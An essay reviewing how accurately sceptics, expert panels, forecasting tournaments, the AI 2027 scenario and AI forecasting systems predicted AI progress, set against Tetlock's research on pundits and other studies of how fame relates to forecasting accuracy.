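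Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who helped to revise that task, was more open about a similar mistake. In March 2025 he mocked inflated predictions about AI on social media, and the discussion led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded the bet by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

### What language models could never do

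Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, has made strong claims about the limits of language models. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains something so obvious. ChatGPT, released that November, could correctly say what happens to the object.

In 2023 LeCun made a mathematical argument which implies that language models should almost always fail at long tasks. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time.

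The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the model can't recover from its mistakes. A system that rereads its work, runs its code and corrects its errors doesn't lose accuracy this way. According to Todd, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that mark in April.

LeCun's defenders can say that he was talking about systems that only predict the next token, and that today's products do more. Marcus can be defended in the same way. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling", meaning ever more data and computing, had failed to produce AGI. That was literally true, but companies had already added other methods, including training by trial and error and giving models longer to work on a problem, and progress sped up.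 Anyone who took the article to mean that AI was about to stall would have been misled.

François Chollet, by contrast, changed his mind in public. He created ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that are easy for people, to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems. Language models scored very poorly on it for years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. Chollet called this an important jump in ability and told people to update their intuitions. He also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. He remains more cautious than Musk about how soon AI will change science.

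### Making things up

Marcus has done better with his claim that language models invent facts. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they don't know an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models on 11% and 4%.

These percentages leave out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers, while one that answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives five or six. A low rate can therefore mean that a model guesses less often, not that it can answer more questions correctly.

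Marcus is right that the strongest models still make things up, but the spread between 4% and 59% suggests that companies can reduce the problem if they are willing to have their models say "I don't know" more often. Plenty of sober, healthy people confidently misremember things, so he also sets a high standard when he says that smart people don't invent things unless they choose to, take drugs or have brain damage.

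*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reports that Zitron, a newsletter writer who also runs a public relations firm, argued in 2024 that AI models would never hallucinate, or make things up, less often than they did then. He thought this would cap AI's performance at about that year's level. Luu had already noticed a way around this in 2024. A program can make a model rewrite its code until the code compiles and passes its tests, which catches invented functions before anyone relies on them. Models can therefore become far more useful wherever something can check their work, even if they keep hallucinating.

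One of Marcus's predictions for 2029 is that "pure" language models will still hallucinate, though he says other designs may do better, according to the prediction market Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. The prediction will be hard to score, since a sceptic can say that any system that stops hallucinating wasn't a pure language model.

### Robots, cars and jobs

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a far more complete record than the other sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he had nearly got wrong and what he had missed. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he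 graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. Six came out in his favour, but he admitted he had been too optimistic in expecting regular sub-orbital tourist flights by 2026.

His cautious predictions about physical technology have mostly held up. He said no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He says nobody has yet shown a robot that can reliably do even one of them. He also predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

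This record looks better than it is because most of the predictions say "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if something happens too soon. Brooks now thinks his date for people on Mars, no earlier than 2032, was "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark it as not wrong. He took more risk where he also gave a latest date. He thinks one of these predictions, that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a large area by 2031, is in grave danger of failing.

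Brooks is also a lenient judge of his own predictions. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo carries passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, so the prediction looks wrong. Brooks keeps it open because Waymo's staff can send a car instructions remotely, for example when a traffic light has lost power. His reading of "driverless" is reasonable, but so was Amodei's explanation, given after his deadline had passed, of whose code he had meant.

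One of the seven early verdicts is that no driverless service will reach 50 big American cities before 2028. Brooks relaxed his definition to count Waymo but excluded Tesla, writing that all its taxis had a person inside or following in another car. Tesla, however, had been reporting miles without a monitor on board since January. By November its driverless cars were in eight cities, and Waymo had planned to be in ten by the end of the year. Brooks will almost certainly be right, but he could have waited until the deadline to judge the prediction.

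Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust AI sells warehouse robots, and he is scathing about the humanoid robots that other firms are building. He told Marcus that no humanoid at work anywhere is even close to 1% as productive as a person. His *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* covers humanoids and language models up to 2036.

Predictions of a slow effect on jobs have also done well. In an April 2026 article listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, Marcus gave nine reasons why AI wasn't going to take people's jobs "yet". American unemployment was still low that November. Moderate optimists such as Todd also expected little effect on employment by now, so this doesn't distinguish them from sceptics.

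### The companies' money

Zitron is best known for saying that the business of AI doesn't make financial sense. In a November 2024 talk he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the companies' results.

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Growth in operating profit, first half of 2026 |
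|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion (up 22%) | $201 billion (up 22%) | $117 billion (up 30%) | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion (up 14%) | $403 billion (up 15%) | $230 billion (up 23%) | 30% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion (up 15%) | $305 billion (up 17%) | $173 billion (up 18%) | 19% |

All three companies grew faster after the talk. Zitron gave no date for "dying", so he could still say that Meta is dying, but his evidence was an outside tracking firm's report that Facebook had lost users, while Meta's own figures showed growing use of its products. The only figure in the table that supports him is Meta's profit, which grew much more slowly than its revenue in 2026. That could mean Meta is spending too much on AI, but a company can do that without dying.

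Zitron also dismissed Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, calling it so unrealistic that Google should have fired Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu reads statements like this as claims of at least 99.9999% certainty, which is a stretch because an insult doesn't state a probability. But even if Zitron meant only 90%, his Brier score for this prediction would be 0.81, and Luu says Zitron is often wrong when he sounds this sure.

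Luu isn't an ideal judge either. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to and dropped the predictions that nobody could test, and he admits that his own article almost certainly contains errors. He also grades harshly. He gives Ray Kurzweil 7% on predictions for which Kurzweil claimed 86%, while the volunteers in the study by Armstrong and colleagues gave much the same predictions 42%. But he did correct one error in Zitron's favour. A Reddit user had listed as a failure Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money.

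In a Reddit comment that Luu reprints, Zitron says people dislike his work because it is thorough and shows up people whose work isn't. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue and found that it counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Zitron's supporters have a better defence, that he is early rather than wrong. That can't be true of his claims that models had stopped improving, and by mid-2026 he had himself admitted to limited improvement, but it might be true of some of his claims about money.

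Nobody knows yet whether the spending on AI will pay off. Fortune (2025) reported in August that data-centre investment had added as much to American economic growth in the first half of the year as consumer spending, which makes up 70% of the economy. According to a post that Marcus reprinted a year later, OpenAI had agreed to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030. Altman said he was worried about the rest of the world's plans, though not his own. But AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

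Zitron now says that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds fewer dated predictions in Zitron's later work. He will therefore miss fewer deadlines, but he also can't get much credit if a crash comes. A crash would not prove him right about the technology either. Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, people would still have the models they had already built.

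## Forecasts by surveys, panels and tournaments

Zitron can stop attaching dates to his predictions, but members of a forecasting panel can't, because the organisers set the question, the deadline and the rule for settling it. The organisers also keep every answer, including the wrong ones. Reporters rarely quote these forecasters by name, but their record is easier to judge than an executive's podcast remarks. Most of them underestimated AI's progress.

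### Who answers, and under what rules

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when AI will reach particular abilities. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 round. Critics of these surveys worry about who doesn't reply. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which covers the previous round, one reader noted that only 15% of those invited had taken part, and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the organisers checked for this kind of bias. If the reader is right anyway, the people who replied took AI more seriously than their colleagues and presumably expected faster progress, yet AI still advanced much faster in mathematics than they forecast.

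Tournaments require more work from participants than surveys do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked participants 172 questions and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 it has regularly sent questions to more than 330 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that some of the superforecasters were among the most accurate 2% in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and others earned the title from Good Judgment, a forecasting company. About a quarter of the industry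 members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The AI Digest, a website, recruited 421 volunteers through X and its newsletter to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most of the volunteers who had worked on AI had done so for five years or less. Half of the volunteers expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but their forecasts came closest on test scores.

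### Test scores

| What they forecast | Forecasters | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
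| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions), end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

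The volunteers' forecasts for RE-Bench show how a median can be more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. Some volunteers forecast scores above the maximum possible, about 1.8, apparently without checking. Their errors didn't matter, because a few extreme forecasts at one end barely move the median.

Epoch AI found that the volunteers' belief in fast progress didn't predict their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

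LEAP's members did worse on similar questions, though many are more eminent. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the volunteers had expected for the end of 2025. About a quarter of the experts and 6% of the public thought AI would all but master the test by the end of 2030. It had done so by September 2026.

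The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro went out of date within days. Panellists answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

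This miss looks a little smaller when counted in problems solved. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set contained only 15 problems, and the best models had each solved one when the panel got the question. The median expert was therefore forecasting about two problems for 2026 and five for 2030, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a modest improvement can change the score a lot. But the forecasters knew which test they were forecasting and could have allowed for a jump.

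Todd thinks he and others misread the shape of progress. If AI improves exponentially, the same advance that doubles a score from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will start out roughly right and then fall far behind.

The question about longer tasks uses the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures on software work. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The 80% time horizon was an hour and a half until 8 May, when METR added an Anthropic model with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that the year-end forecast had therefore nearly come true before the survey closed.

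The same panel forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would grow from three hours to eight in five or six months, reaching eight around October 2026. A single strong model may have been ahead of the trend, but even at half that speed the experts' date would still be about three years too late.

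### Mathematics

The worst miss in any of these exercises is in the December 2024 survey. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less. Still, a 60% chance spread over 15 years puts a low probability on the year in which it happened. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening before the end of 2027.

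By the summer of 2026, forecasters had much better information, because AI had already settled well-known conjectures. Yet *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters put the chance of a Millennium problem being solved that year at only 5%. One such miss would prove little, but nearly all the misses in mathematics have been underestimates, which is hard to attribute to chance.

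### Revenue, danger and public concern

Forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory were less consistent. The AI Digest volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error was the organisers' fault. They gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, instead of about $6.4 billion. Many volunteers expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the old number explains less than a quarter of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which even people who expected machines to overtake humanity within a few years had not foreseen. LEAP's superforecasters later made the same mistake about 2026, on a smaller scale.

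The volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was a little over 0.6%. The volunteers may have overestimated public concern because they think about AI risk much more often than most people do.

The volunteers also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median volunteer gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would go up, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three went up. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and most of the error came from the weapons forecast. Many volunteers had doubted that models could give real help to non-experts. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI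 dropped the category from its framework in April 2025, which is a risk of relying on a company's own document to settle a question.

### Accuracy on other subjects

The 2022 tournament is the best check on whether forecasters were bad at predicting AI in particular or at forecasting in general, because the same people made forecasts on several subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

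| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though both groups put every result below 50%. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four. A single test favours the experts by only two or three to one, compared with about 65 to one if the questions were independent and the four ratios could be multiplied.

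Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

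In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. That helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, which is probably part of why the two groups did equally well over all 38 questions. Someone who always expects new technology to arrive quickly will seem accurate about AI but not about hydrogen.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's, though it didn't beat the trend rule.

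The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the 38 questions would show whose estimates of long-term catastrophe to trust, but the people with the best scores were spread across the range of opinion on existential risk, much like those with the worst. More questions fall due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

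### Questions settled by a vote

Nobody can look up whether AI progress has been "rapid", so LEAP's organisers sometimes settle such questions by polling the panel. In one question they described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one, which the institute's first report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

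Outside readers pointed out that the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The panellist's best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another panellist with no view about AI could also answer 26% by assuming that colleagues tend to exaggerate. At least one member of the panel later said he had misread the question, and others probably had too.

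The critics also objected that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option to choose. Even in that scenario, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030.

The institute corrected the wording. It has a decent reason for asking the question this way, since a vote in 2030 will let it score its panellists. Only one of the report's 18 questions was affected, so the other results stand. But newspapers like to print numbers such as the rapid-progress figure, and most readers would misunderstand it.

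In spring 2026 the panel's organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the desk work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost. They asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in which year that would happen. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happened, the year 2050.

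The 2050 date is too early for even odds overall because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Even odds overall correspond to 62.5% of the cases in which it does agree (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put half of those cases before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065, so the date with even odds is in the late 2050s. That is the date of the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the arrival itself. Even so, it is about thirty years later than the dates most company leaders give, and the experts had just guessed too low in a seven-month forecast.

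The panel has slowly raised its ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8, the same experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. One of its main writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Many readers found the timeline absurdly fast. The writers included many numbers so that people could check the scenario.

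In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule, and got an overall figure of about 0.65. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 would become 32, and its year of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

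The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it fairer to average within categories first, which made them look worse. In July, as more data came in, they raised their estimate to about 0.75. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that by August they thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

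The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best model got 74.5%. Its revenue forecast for the leading company in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Its description of AI assistants that could order a meal but struggled to find regular users was about right for 2025.

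The group's forecast of time horizons is harder to grade because the published graph contained a mistake. Progress was slightly faster than the group's model had implied, but only about two-thirds as fast as the published curve, which is the appropriate one to grade.

The writers also changed their own forecasts, first to later dates and then back. For several months they forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo thought there were even odds of this by late 2029, well after the scenario's date. He had moved his forecast to mid-2028 by April and to November 2027 by August. His co-writers gave January 2029 and January 2030.

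The forecasts changed again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, with a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

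Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up comes from AI doing the work. They take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

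They say that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why, which most forecasters don't do. But the new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up at one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the model that had just failed, after they kept only the versions that fitted METR's estimate. They also use the forecast to call for an urgent pause in AI development, so they are advocates as well as forecasters. Anyone can check their main prediction at the end of 2027.

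Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter on AI, is a smaller example of self-grading. In January its writer listed five things she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing in 2026, and five harder things she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should come true by the end of December, and about three by mid-August if they come true at a steady rate.

On 13 August she judged that two of the predicted milestones had clearly been reached, since AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought a simple video game made from a short instruction probably counted too, and that research worthy of a top mathematics journal, one of the 20% predictions, counted in spirit. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.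 Three or four successes is close to the number she had expected by then, so the count alone doesn't support her conclusion, and most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver said they would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two years. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount both predictions in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and report that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025.

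Cowen's prediction was more accurate. By July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked just above the superforecasters on the market questions.

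The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the superforecasters last gave answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, while they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to defend them, but research on forecasting teams supports its point.

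Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found that when it showed GPT-4.5 the market price for a question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether anyone on ForecastBench had done better than the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Neither did the superforecasters' median. If AI systems match superforecasters on these questions, that may only mean that both are about as good as the market.

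Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear by chance about 93% of the time.

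The best bots are much better than the average one. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, and people took the top four places in the individual ranking. But in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, and he now thinks it is close. He has been working with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in his new view, but the scores support it.

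Alexander goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. He makes an exception for questions about AI, where the human and AI forecasters with the best records have both underestimated progress year after year. Both groups gave the 5% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved in 2026. If AI systems rely on market prices and other people's forecasts, they will repeat the same errors, which on AI have mostly been underestimates of progress.

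## Does prominence go with accuracy?

The executives, scientists and critics who make headlines rarely sit on forecasting panels, whose members are mostly unknown to newspaper readers. Readers who can't check an expert's record might take fame as a sign of accuracy, a sign of inaccuracy or neither. The best-known evidence that famous experts are less accurate comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political predictions, which he began in the 1980s.

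### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience in their field. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

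Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, counts 82,361 predictions, while Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, say there were 28,000. A third of 82,361 is about 27,500, so Begley probably counted the three probabilities in each prediction separately.

The average expert in Philip Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but among the experts, a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made no difference to accuracy.

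Begley writes that the best predictor of accuracy was fame: "the more feted by the media, the worse". Tetlock's own figures, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), are more modest. Experts who tended to weigh both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). This habit of mind therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention. If it were the only link between overconfidence and fame, the two would have a very weak correlation of about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.28).

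There may be other links, since Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than obscure colleagues. But overconfidence is only one part of inaccuracy, and The New Yorker describes a weak correlation between how interesting pundits are and how accurate they are. The study is good evidence that readers shouldn't trust a forecaster because of fame, but it doesn't show that the most famous expert in a group is usually the least accurate.

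### One big idea or many small ones

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the two types foxes and hedgehogs, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, such as that free markets work or that multi-ethnic states fall apart. Foxes know many small things, take ideas from several camps and change direction halfway through an argument. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes "however". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting more of the same.

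The most extreme hedgehogs did very badly. According to Tetlock's *The problem with punditry*, between 1985 and 2005 "boomsters" gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance on average, and 15% of them came true. "Doomsters" gave bleak ones a 70% chance, and 12% came true. If every forecast had been equal to the average, the Brier scores would be about 0.38 and 0.44, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time.

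Tetlock explains the popularity of overconfident experts with the example of a television producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years. The other lists the sources of instability, then the forces holding the country together, and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. Most producers would book the first guest. Tetlock adds that overconfident people may also seek attention, so the causation probably runs both ways. Hardly anyone checks forecasts afterward, so being wrong has few consequences for the first guest.

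This mechanism seems plausible for AI coverage too, because reporters look for people who will take a definite view. If it applies, we would expect the press to favour hedgehogs of every kind, including those who are sure AI will disappoint.

Tetlock's study has limits. In *Tackling Tetlock*, on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately asked hard, controversial questions, so experts might do much better on ordinary ones. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock said regional experts had been most right about the Iraq War, so specialist knowledge helped in at least one important case. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the participants had no public contest to win and that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. They may not have tried as hard as they could, and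 nobody can look up how a particular celebrity did.

### Television pundits, baseball and shares

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Hamilton College students Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues scored named people instead. They randomly chose 26 columnists, politicians and regular Sunday talk show guests from a list of 56, and graded their predictions from September 2007 to December 2008. Six did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did not differ significantly from one. The college's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, gives these counts as nine, two and 14, which add up to only 25 people.

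The students had 472 predictions in all, an average of about 18 per person, and fewer than ten for some. Someone with ten predictions would have to get nine right for the result to be clearly better than luck. The finding that most pundits are no better than a coin flip is therefore mostly a result of the small samples.

The students found that firm predictions ("will" or "won't") came true more often than those with a "probably" in them. This was their most surprising result, and it goes against Tetlock. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that guests prepare for the obvious topics and say "maybe" when they are unsure, which would make confidence a fairly good sign of accuracy. But everyone in the sample was already prominent, so we can't tell from this study whether obscure people would have done better.

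Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, collected 1.6 million predictions about baseball games from Twitter during the 2012 playoffs. They counted a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as saying a team would "destroy" its opponents rather than beat them. Among professional pundits, consistent confidence went with almost 17% more followers, and a perfect record with only about 3.5% more. For amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. Amateurs have no editor or producer choosing them, so audiences themselves seem to want confidence. Accuracy still helped slightly, which is different from finding that famous forecasters are less accurate.

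The closest match to Begley's version comes from the stock market. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) studied more than 29,000 people who gave share tips on the site StockTwits between 2013 and 2017. They estimate that 28% were skilled, with tips that beat the market by 2.6% a month, while another 56% gave tips that lost 2.3% a month. This second group had the most followers, and an investor could have made 1.2% a month by doing the opposite of what they advised.

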